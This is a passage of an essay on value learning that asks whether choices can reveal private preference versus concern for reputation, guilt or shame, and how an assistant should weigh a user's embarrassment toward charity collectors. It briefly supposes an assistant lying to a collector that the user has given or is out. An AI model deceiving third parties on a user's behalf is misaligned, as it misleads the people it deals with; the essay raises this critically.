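Even a learner that knows exactly how someone chooses can't separate her private preference from her concern for an audience if the audience never changes. Suppose it knows that she follows the softmax rule with a temperature of $1. In public, she gives a stranger $5 rather than nothing 88% of the time. Under the rule, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in utility divided by the temperature:

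ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

So giving in public is worth about $2 more to her than keeping the money. She may privately prefer giving by $2 and not care who is watching. Or she may be entirely selfish, privately prefer keeping the money by $5, and value the audience's reaction at $7. Any private and audience values that add up to $2 fit her choices equally well, and observing a thousand more public choices would only make the estimate of that total more precise.

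Unlike the ambiguity between rewards and planners, this one has a remedy, since an experimenter can change the audience and leave the payoffs alone.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to separate the motives is to change whether other people can see the choice. If the same woman gives only 27% of the time when nobody will know, the logarithm of the odds is about −1. If she chooses as carefully in private as in public, with a temperature of $1, she privately prefers keeping the money by $1, and the audience is worth $3 to her. If her private temperature is $2, she prefers keeping the money by $2, and the audience is worth $4. The estimate of her motives therefore depends on an assumption about her planner. The $3 may also include guilt, not just concern for her image.

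A priced exit measures how much the whole situation is worth in dollars to the person deciding whether to leave. Someone who cares only about payoffs, and likes money, should never leave a $10 game for less than $10. If a woman would leave for $8, she must be willing to give up at least $2 to avoid keeping everything while the receiver knows about it. A woman who gives $5 only because the receiver expects it would leave for anything over $5. If a woman who gives $5 would leave only for $8 or more, giving is worth $3 to her beyond the $5 she keeps, but the price doesn't show how much of that comes from the receiver's welfare and how much from his good opinion of her.

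Disclosing expectations separates how much someone minds disappointing another person from how much he thinks the other person expects. Bob, in the earlier example, shares $4 with Ann if θq is at least 1, where θ is his sensitivity to guilt and q is the chance she puts on his sharing. If he shares without being told q, he might have a θ of 2 and believe that q is 60%, or a θ of 1.25 and believe that q is 96%, because θq would be 1.2 in both cases. If an experimenter tells him q and he starts to share when it reaches 80%, his θ is 1.25. But he may also learn from Ann's expectation what people consider appropriate, so he could respond to it without feeling any guilt. In the experiments that disclosed expectations, people on average hardly responded to them.

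Changing the set of options tests whether someone cares about alternatives she doesn't take. When dictators can also take the receiver's money, the receiver may expect less of them and think better of a dictator who merely keeps her own, so a fall in giving could have several causes. An experimenter could narrow them down by telling only the dictator about the extra option. The receiver's expectations and opinions would then stay the same, so a fall in giving would have to come from the dictator's own view of what is appropriate or from a hint she took from the experimenter.

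The motives predict different responses to these changes. An outcome-only model predicts no response to any of them, and no paid exits:

| Change | Guilt aversion | Concern for the receiver's opinion | Following a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance may have decided, but the receiver expects as much as before | No change | Gives less | No change |
| She learns that the receiver expects more | Gives more | Little change | May give more |
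| She can pay to leave without his knowing | May leave | May leave | May leave |
| Only she learns that she could also take his money | No change | No change | May give less |

A concern for self-image would look much like norm-following in this table, which is one reason the two are hard to separate. The table also shows why the paid exit, though the most striking result against outcome-only models, does little to identify which other motive people are acting on.

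Battigalli and Dufwenberg stress that such tests need variation that the experimenter creates. Outside laboratories, people usually choose their own audiences. Someone who gives anonymously to one charity and publicly to another may just prefer one of the charities, so a learner can't treat records of her giving as an experiment. Random assignment shows only how a group responds on average, while an assistant needs to know about one person. The assistant could observe her in public and in private, but she might notice what was changing and respond to that.

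### Shame in the choice between menus

Economists have also asked what someone's choices reveal when she first chooses a menu and then chooses from it. In *Ashamed to be Selfish* (2008, published in final form in 2012), Dillenberger and Sadowski study a person who divides money with a passive recipient. The recipient sees what she picks from the menu but not how she came to have that menu. If her choices between menus meet the conditions they list, those choices identify her selfish ranking, her norm of fairness and her shame at falling short of it.

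A simple example shows why the earlier choice matters. Suppose two women each have $10, and the menu lets them give the recipient any whole amount from nothing up to some limit M, which is at most $5. The ashamed woman loses $1.20 of utility for each dollar by which her gift m falls short of the fairest one available. The altruist gains $1.20 for each dollar the recipient gets:

Ashamed: 10 − m − 1.2(M − m)
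Altruist: 10 − m + 1.2m

The two formulas differ only by 1.2M, which doesn't depend on the gift, so both women give the same amount from every such menu. Both would also pass Andreoni and Miller's test of consistency. Dillenberger and Sadowski likewise identify a condition under which choices driven by shame can look altruistic.

The two women can be told apart by letting them choose between menus. With a limit of $5, both give $5, but the game is worth $5 to the ashamed woman and $11 to the altruist. If someone quietly offers them a menu with only ($9, $0) in place of the game, the ashamed woman accepts and the altruist refuses. The exit experiment offered much the same choice, except that its dictators had already divided the money.

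This method works only if she feels no shame about choosing the menu. If she would despise herself for avoiding the recipient, she might refuse the $9 and look like an altruist. The ashamed woman's formula is the same as the one Dana and colleagues proposed, except that hers uses the fairest available gift and theirs uses the gift the recipient expects. To separate shame from guilt, an experimenter would have to change either the fairest available gift or the expected gift while holding the other fixed.

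Saito proposes a related model with separate parameters for altruism, pride, shame and the temptation to act selfishly. A person's choice between menus could reveal temptation. Someone who wants to share but fears she will give in should prefer a menu with only the equal split to one that also lets her keep everything. Someone who takes pride in resisting should prefer the larger menu, even though she will choose the equal split from it.

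### Two layers of preference

A different method looks for contradictions that a single preference can't explain. Cunningham and de Quidt, in *Implicit Preferences*, describe a manager filling a job who picks the woman whenever a man and a woman are equally qualified, but picks the man whenever their qualifications differ. Suppose the candidates have degrees in either law or economics. The manager then chooses:

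- the woman with a law degree over the man with a law degree,
- the man with a law degree over the woman with an economics degree,
- the woman with an economics degree over the man with an economics degree,
- the man with an economics degree over the woman with a law degree.

These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the four candidates can explain them. Cunningham and de Quidt propose that the manager explicitly prefers women but implicitly prefers men. A choice between candidates who differ only in sex plainly reveals the manager's attitude to sex, but if they also differ in their degrees, the manager can favour the man without it being obvious why. In general, they call a preference for an attribute implicit if its influence grows as the attribute is mixed with others, or "diluted".

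Researchers usually measure implicit preferences with data other than choices, such as response times, as Cunningham and de Quidt note in *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice*, an earlier version of the paper. Their method needs only choices between two options, or ratings of several options side by side. They applied it to two published datasets and found evidence of implicit selfishness, implicit discrimination and implicit attitudes to risk.

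A value learner can use this method without observing private choices, because the other attributes provide the cover. But the method doesn't identify the reason for the two layers. Cunningham and de Quidt show that the same pattern can arise from a wish to send a good signal, rule-following, or associations that the person may not notice. A manager who hides a preference for men and one with an unconscious bias against women could make the same four choices.

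### Inferring reputation from one televised choice

People readily infer motives from much less evidence than this. Cognitive scientists model these inferences with inverse planning. An inverse planning model assumes that a person acts more or less rationally on her beliefs and preferences, and it uses Bayes' rule to infer them from her action. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) added reputation to such a model in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*.

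The study used "Split or Steal", the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk in front of an audience and then secretly choose whether to split or steal the pot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should steal, because stealing never pays less than splitting. Real contestants split about half the time.

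The model starts with a version of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. For each possible result, a player gets

w₁ · v(own winnings) − w₂ · v(amount ahead) − w₃ · v(amount behind)

where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and v is roughly a logarithm, so that an extra $1,000 matters less in a large pot. (The model also measures winnings against what the player expected to win.) She averages this over what she thinks the other player will do. The public version of the game adds

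− r₁ · v(ŵ₁ · pot) + r₂ · v(ŵ₂ · pot) + r₃ · v(ŵ₃ · pot)

Here ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and ŵ₃ are the weights she thinks an audience would attribute to her after seeing her choice, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ measure how much she cares about each. She wants people to think that she isn't greedy, doesn't like taking advantage of others, and won't let others take advantage of her. The model computes what an audience would infer from each action, then puts the result into her utility.

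To interpret a choice, the model considers many imaginary players with different weights and beliefs, and counts more heavily those who would probably have made that choice. After a player splits, the model lowers its estimate of how much he cares about money and raises its estimates of how much he dislikes getting ahead and how much he wants to look fair. Human observers made much the same inferences. Both therefore treat a split as evidence of private fairness and of concern for reputation, without separating the two. One choice between two actions can't determine six weights and a belief, so the inferred motives depend heavily on what the observer assumed beforehand.

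Houlihan and colleagues then tested the model on a richer kind of judgement. In the main test, 1,512 people saw a player's photograph, a short description of the player, the size of the pot and both players' choices, and predicted how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions. The researchers compared their full model with one that learned nothing from the player's choice about his motives, and with one that considered only money. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the human predictions:

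| Model | Agreement on emotions overall | Agreement on how individual players differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The money-only model did badly on guilt, envy, gratitude and respect, and even on joy. For a pot of a given size, people expected a player who split and won half to feel about as much joy as one who stole and won twice as much. This is good evidence that observers think players care about more than money. It is weaker evidence about reputation, because the money-only model leaves out both equity and reputation, so either could account for the difference. The money-only model also has far fewer variables to fit the emotions with.

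Most importantly, these results concern what observers infer, which may differ from what the players wanted. Houlihan and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the observers were right, and there are reasons to doubt that they were. Observers thought a software engineer cared more than a city councilman about not letting others take advantage of him, although they knew almost nothing else about either man. In Stanley and colleagues' experiment, players initially expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choices they were predicting showed the reverse.

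A model of this kind could still supply some of the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong ask for, because it describes assumptions that people already share. A learner that adopted them would usually interpret people as their neighbours do, even when the neighbours are wrong.

### Relationships, politeness and guilt

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extend the approach to actions whose cost depends on who is involved. If two people bite from the same burrito, an ordinary model infers that both wanted some. Most observers would also infer that they are close. In the new model, an action costs physical effort plus discomfort:

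discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, I is their intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. If sharing a burrito has a risk of 0.8 and γ is 1, the discomfort is 0.6 for two acquaintances with an intimacy of 0.25, but only 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. The acquaintances would do better to fetch a knife if that took an effort of 0.3.

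The meaning of sharing therefore depends on the alternatives. If the food truck had only one burrito left and no knife, sharing it would be weaker evidence of intimacy. Chen and colleagues use a language model to list what else the pair could have done and rate each action's effort and risk, so nobody has to list the alternatives by hand. They report that the full model captures people's inferences across six experiments with 1,554 participants. Like Houlihan and colleagues, they model how people interpret a story, which doesn't show what the people in it would feel.

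Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also use such a model to interpret the choices of language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They start from a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues fitted to human choices. For example, someone who has baked a bad cake asks a speaker what she thought of it. The speaker's utility has three parts: how accurately her answer conveys her opinion, how good it makes the baker feel, and how well it shows the balance between honesty and kindness that she wants the baker to see in her. The third part is a form of image concern.

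The range of possible answers helps separate these goals. A speaker who cared only about accuracy would call a one-star cake terrible, and one who cared only about kindness would call it amazing. People trying to be both honest and kind more often said something indirect, such as "not amazing". The weight on appearances was 0.62 for people trying only to be informative, 0.54 for those trying to be both, and 0.44 for those trying only to be kind.

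Murthy and colleagues gave the same task to several language models from early 2025. When they told the models to be informative or kind, the models' fitted weights shifted in the expected directions, and by more than people's did. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on accuracy than on kindness. The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, so they describe a pattern in the answers. But a language model could produce that pattern by copying people who wanted to appear considerate, without having that aim itself.

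A learner could apply the same method to the formulas for guilt and reciprocity. Houlihan and colleagues already use Bayes' rule to invert a utility function whose reputation term depends on beliefs. For guilt, the learner would have to infer both how much a person minds disappointing others and what she thinks they expect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that a person's sensitivity to guilt can stay the same from one game to another, whereas kindness depends on the options in each game. An estimate of this sensitivity might therefore help predict her behaviour in a new situation, as long as the learner knew what people there expected. For reciprocity, the learner would also have to know what each person could have done instead.

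### Evidence besides choices

A learner can make some of these inferences more easily by asking people what they believe. A choice depends on both what someone wants and what she expects, so it helps to have separate evidence about her beliefs, such as the predictions that Stanley and colleagues collected.

Asking people about their motives is riskier because the motive that distorts their choices can also distort their answers. A woman who gives to look generous, for example, also has a reason to say that she gives to help. Her answers about what the receiver expects are less likely to be distorted this way, though she may still exaggerate his expectations to excuse her choice.

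Experimenters can also ask about feelings that someone has avoided. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a brain-imaging study of guilt by Chang and colleagues, who later asked participants how guilty they would have felt if they had returned a different amount of money. This question can apply to people who avoided guilt by sharing, although they may not know what they would have felt.

Response times also carry some information. People often decide faster when they have a stronger preference, as Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) explain in *Revealed strength of preference*. A dictator who gives $5 after a long hesitation was probably close to indifferent. But her hesitation doesn't show whether she was weighing the money against the receiver's welfare or against his opinion of her.

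A philosophical proposal would have learners infer values from other values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but it can't say that she values one thing because of another. De Font-Reaulx therefore writes the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things she values:

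V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The woman who gives a collector $5 fits the same formula. Suppose she doesn't care about the charity itself but values the collector's good opinion at $8. If she thinks giving raises the chance that he thinks well of her from 25% to 100%, the gift is worth 0.75 × $8 = $6 to her, so she gives. If the collector can't see who gave, the gift doesn't affect his opinion, so it is worth nothing to her and she doesn't give. A learner with a correct model of her motive could predict this without any data on how she acts when giving is anonymous.

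De Font-Reaulx argues that the structure of people's values makes them far more predictable than researchers tend to assume. For example, he can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without having seen the stranger near one. This is plausible where people largely share the basic values and agree about causes, as they do with scorpions. The argument helps less with the $5, because concern for the charity and concern for the collector's opinion are both common. The learner would need other evidence, such as how she behaves towards people whose opinion can't affect her. The proposal gives the learner a way to combine such evidence, but no experiment has yet shown how well this works.

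Some theorists object to all methods that put beliefs into the utility function. Analysts normally work out someone's utility for money from her choices between gambles. But if her utility includes guilt, it also depends on what another person expects, which she can't observe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that standard theory then can't separate her utility from her beliefs, just as Bob's sharing didn't separate θ from q. They reply that standard identification also needs far-fetched assumptions, and that Edi Karni and others have found conditions under which the separation is possible for at least some motives, such as guilt. They consider a theory scientific even without this separation if experiments can refute its predictions.

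This is a good defence of psychological game theory as science, but it isn't enough for a value learner. A researcher can tolerate two explanations that predict the same choices, but an assistant may have to act in a new situation where the two call for different actions. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues) discusses six approaches that together help identify people's actual interests when their choices don't reveal them, which suggests that no single kind of evidence is enough.

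But the objection doesn't favour outcome-only models, because Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to them too, so they also depend on assumptions that can't be inferred from choices. One is that nobody's utility depends on what other people believe, and the private game gives fairly strong evidence against that.

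## Whether a concern for appearances is a value to be served

Suppose an assistant has enough varied evidence to know why its user gives to charity collectors. She cares a little about the charities, but she gives mostly because refusing embarrasses her. The assistant screens her visitors and answers requests in her name, so it has to decide how much her embarrassment matters. It could treat embarrassment like anything else she wants to avoid, ignore it as something that shouldn't influence decisions, or count it only if she would defend it after thinking it over.

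### A collector on the way

A collector is coming to ask for $5. Each dollar the charity receives is worth 40 cents to her. Being asked costs her $1 in discomfort even if she gives, and refusing costs another $6 in shame. So she gives when asked, but she would pay up to $4 not to be asked. The table shows her utility in dollars, and what an assistant would calculate if it left out one of her concerns:

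| What happens | Her utility | Without discomfort and shame | Without concern for the charity | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visit, no gift | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| No visit, $5 by post | −3 | −3 | −5 | $5 |
| Visit, she gives $5 | −4 | −3 | −6 | $5 |
| Visit, she refuses | −7 | 0 | −7 | $0 |

### Counting the shame

An assistant that takes her shame into account will keep the collector away if it can do so unnoticed, and give him $5 if he turns up anyway. Keeping him away saves her $4 and costs the charity $5.

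The main argument for serving a concern for appearances is that shame is painful. The gym members who paid to keep their attendance private were trying to avoid shame they expected to feel, and shame is no less unpleasant because it depends on another person's opinion. Most people would also defend caring what others think, within limits, since someone who didn't care at all would be hard to live with.

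But the assistant needs to know whether she wants to deserve the collector's good opinion or only to have it. Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. If the assistant falsely told the collector that she had already given, he would think well of her and she would keep her $5. That would suit someone who wants only his good opinion, but someone who wants to deserve it would feel like a fraud. A utility function that includes only what observers believe can't represent this difference, and an assistant that maximised it would lie whenever lying was cheaper than giving.

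The people the charity helps are also affected. If $5 helps them more than the visit harms her, keeping the collector away makes things worse overall. But collectors also embarrass people who give nothing. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier estimated that their door-to-door campaigns lowered the average utility of the households they approached, though the estimate leaves out the good the money did.

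Posting $5 would be better for both sides than a visit, because she avoids the discomfort and the charity saves the collector's time. An assistant that considers only her interests still won't post anything, since sending nothing is better for her. The charity loses mainly because the assistant works for her.

### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) considers a standard objection to utilitarianism. If only the amount of utility matters, feeding a starving person and indulging a sadist can count equally. Many philosophers respond by appealing to rights. Goodin suggests first trying to "launder" people's preferences, which means refusing to count some kinds of preferences when adding up utilities. To do this, we have to know why people want what they want, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't show.

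*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) compares several ways to choose which preferences to exclude. The economist John Harsanyi would exclude those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our duties to others rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite. This rule would not exclude the woman's preference, which comes from shame, because she wishes nobody harm. It would exclude her preference only if she wanted, say, to make a neighbour look mean.

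Ronald Dworkin would exclude more. He would count personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, but not external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might support a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that if external preferences counted, someone's share would depend on how much other people liked him. He thought counting them was a kind of double counting, but H.L.A. Hart replied that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them. Chang accepts Dworkin's distinction but finds the double-counting argument circular.

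If the assistant followed Dworkin's rule, which was designed to keep prejudice out of public policy, it would count her shame but not her concern for the charity. Dworkin doesn't define a "good", but Chang suggests that he may mean a person's own sensory or physical experiences. Her shame is such an experience, whereas the 40 cents of value she gets from each dollar the charity receives depends on what happens to other people. The assistant would pay up to $6 to prevent the visit, although she would pay only $4, so it would act more selfishly than she does.

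Chang raises a similar objection. Dworkin's rule ignores the satisfaction environmentalists get from acting on their convictions, so it implies that a planner should discourage them from recycling. It would also stop an opera singer from performing if the fee alone wasn't enough and she sang partly because she enjoyed pleasing an audience. Chang would let people's moral and altruistic preferences guide their own lives but not count them as reasons to control other people's. This seems right for the woman's $5, which is hers to spend for whatever reason she likes.

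To leave her shame out of the calculation, then, the assistant's designers would need a rule aimed specifically at concern for appearances. They might argue that social pressure extracts money from people, so an assistant shouldn't give in to it. But once the assistant ignores her discomfort and shame, it rates preventing the visit and refusing the collector in her name equally. If preventing the visit takes any effort, it will refuse him. The charity then gets nothing, and she still feels the shame. If a refusal through the assistant embarrasses her as much as one in person, she ends up at −7, the worst result in the table.

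Refusing could still be better for her in the long run. If the charity sends someone every year until she refuses, giving twice costs her $8, while refusing once is as bad for her as losing $7 and ends the visits. But an assistant that counts her shame can make the same calculation, so this isn't a reason to ignore her shame.

### When one person's pride is another's shame

A stronger argument for discounting image is that it can be relative. In the blood donation example, observers thought better of donors than of everyone else only when there was no payment, but the value they attributed to all 100 people averaged $6 with or without payment.

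This holds generally if observers draw correct conclusions. Learning who gives raises their opinion of some people and lowers their opinion of others, but their average estimate must still match the true average. If each unit of esteem is worth the same to everyone, publicity creates as much shame as pride, but it creates more shame if people mind looking worse than average more than they enjoy looking better.

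A company that designs assistants for a whole town therefore can't make everyone look more generous than average. If every assistant arranged small, visible gifts, observers would learn to mostly ignore them, and users would spend money without raising their average standing. The charities would still gain, and some users might find that worthwhile, but improved reputations can't justify the whole expense.

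The argument counts mainly against helping users outshine each other. It doesn't show that the assistant should ignore one woman's shame, since sparing her a visit needn't lower anyone else's reputation, at least if nobody notices.

### Whether the public or the private choice counts

Economists often prefer to judge someone's welfare by her choices rather than by a theory about which motives are worthy. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) extended this approach to people whose choices vary with the circumstances. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation, such as which option a form presents as the default, that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. They consider a person better off with x than with y if she never chooses y when x is available.

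If the analyst treats an audience as an ancillary condition, this rule doesn't determine whether the woman is better off giving $5 or keeping it, because she gives in public and keeps the money in private. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. But the woman understands in both cases that the charity will get $5 if she gives. An analyst who calls the private choice her real one needs other grounds for that, and so does someone who thinks people act on their best values when others are watching.

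Treating the audience as part of what she is choosing removes the conflict. She would rather have no visit than give at the door, and would rather give at the door than refuse. These preferences are consistent, and they match her own utility column in the table. For this case, it's the better description because she is willing to pay to avoid an audience, and a description that treated the audience as irrelevant couldn't explain why.

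This still requires a judgement about what should matter to her, as Broome's rule for separating outcomes did. It also assumes that her choice to avoid the collector is free of the same pressure. If she has to ask the charity not to call, she may be too embarrassed to ask, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that she welcomes visits.

### What she would endorse

The assistant could instead serve only the concerns she would keep after careful thought. Harsanyi proposed something similar when he distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true ones. According to Chang, he defined true preferences as those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for choosing.

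This helps most when her shame depends on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he falsely believes it's nearly harmless. The woman might believe that the collector will despise her for weeks, when he will have forgotten her by the next house. If knowing this would reduce her shame at refusing from $6 to $1, refusing would cost her $2 in all and giving would cost her $4. The assistant should tell her this, but it shouldn't refuse for her before she believes it, because until then refusing still costs her $7.

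People can also disagree with their own desires without being wrong about any facts. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of a drug addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. It also describes a test in which children point to one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the other. Three-year-olds often point to the fuller tray and so get fewer treats, but that doesn't mean they prefer fewer. Sotala tentatively suggests that value learners should give more weight to what people like than to what they merely feel driven to do. By this standard, her giving at the door would get little weight, since she doesn't enjoy it.

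What the assistant should do then depends on what she concludes. She might decide that embarrassment keeps her from being stingy and ask it to let collectors in, even though each visit costs her $4. The charity would then get its $5. Or she might decide that the doorstep is a bad place to choose a charity, in which case the assistant would turn collectors away and send money to one she has chosen. If she just wants to be left alone, the assistant would turn collectors away and send no money.

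### An audience in the mind

This approach assumes that reflection can free her from the audience's influence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives reasons to doubt this in *Social drives 2*. He proposes that most people have an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes them feel good when someone they admire seems pleased with them and bad when that person seems displeased. The drive also responds to imagined reactions, which Byrnes thinks is why people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching.

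He argues that the drive also shapes how people see themselves. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she'll see walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he concludes that the desires people endorse are roughly the ones that would impress their friends and idols.

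If so, asking the woman what she endorses partly replaces the collector with a different audience. She may defend doorstep giving if her friends admire warmth, and bank transfers to carefully chosen charities if they admire effectiveness. Similarly, Byrnes thinks that taking a higher-paid job in order to give more away became more common because there is now a community that admires it.

Byrnes's theory fits many familiar observations, but the evidence for the mechanism is thin, and he says that the relevant groups of brain cells are hypothetical. A reader objected that a wish for approval can't explain why people began punishing others for breaking norms, because punishing someone wins approval only if observers already understand it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that anger may have come first, from ordinary conflicts such as two sisters wanting different dinners. Once people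 learned that anger shows what someone cares about, they could use it to win approval. The reader found this plausible, but neither offered a test.

Byrnes is mainly interested in whether AI systems should have such a drive themselves. When a reader suggested that the drive might achieve most of the alignment we need, Byrnes answered that he had strong concerns it wouldn't work in very capable systems. He also notes that people drift away from friends who disapprove of them, and that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers. An assistant that served the drive in its user by turning away everyone who might make her ashamed could leave her surrounded by flatterers too.

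Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, had expressed a broader worry in "Morality is Scary", a 2021 essay that Byrnes cites. Dai argued that most people get their morality from competing for status, whereas alignment researchers tend to assume that people doubt their moral beliefs and want to improve them by reasoning. He quoted Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which mentions a study in which only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous. This is weak evidence if many donors were relatives of the recipients, since relatives could hardly donate anonymously. Dai feared that people would ask an aligned AI system to make them more moral, partly meaning that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. He found some futures with aligned AI more frightening than human extinction.

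One commenter replied that nearly everyone's morality is partly a status game, including that of philosophers, who compete in a group that rewards different things. The commenter thought that people's real values are largely innate and that status mainly affects which values they claim to have. When Dai asked for evidence, the commenter offered only some links and a general reference to theories of signalling.

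This disagreement affects how a value learner should treat status. If status only hides people's values, the learner should try to remove its influence, but if status helps create those values, doing so may leave little that people would recognise as their own. Byrnes's account supports the second view, although he also allows that people have drives unrelated to approval. Reflection can still correct factual mistakes and let someone decide whose approval matters to her, but it probably can't reveal what she would want if she had never cared what anyone thought.

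### When the assistant gives her away

An assistant can also reveal what its user wants to hide. If it knows that she wouldn't give if no one were watching, and acts on that in front of the collector, he learns it too. Even keeping him away can reveal it.

Suppose 60 of the 100 households on a street would rather avoid collectors and 40 are happy to see them. At first, half of each group fails to answer the door, usually because they're out, so the chance that an unanswered door belongs to a reluctant household is still 60%. Then the reluctant households get assistants that never let a collector in. All 60 of their doors go unanswered, along with 20 of the others, so the chance rises to 60/80, or 75%. If the assistants put up a "no collectors" notice and only reluctant households have one, the chance that a household with a notice is reluctant is 100%.

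Assistants can avoid exposing reluctant givers by treating them the same as willing ones. If every assistant asked charities to write instead of visiting, using one would reveal nothing about a household's generosity. People who liked the visits would lose them, but they could still give by post. A single assistant can't hide its user's reluctance this way, and if it falsely says that she's out, it protects her by deceiving the collector.

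Even asking her what she wants can be a problem. Dai wrote in a later comment that talking about status is generally bad for one's status, because nobody wants to admit to holding values in order to look good. She is even less likely to admit that she gives to avoid embarrassment if her family or the company that runs the assistant can read her answer. The question may also hurt her, since she may not think of herself as someone who gives for that reason.

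It would be better to ask whether she'd like to give a fixed sum by post each year and have no one visit. Someone who is busy, shy or careful about choosing charities could say yes as easily as someone who resents being asked. If the sum were $5, she would be $1 better off than with a visit, the charity would get just as much, and she wouldn't have to say why she agreed.
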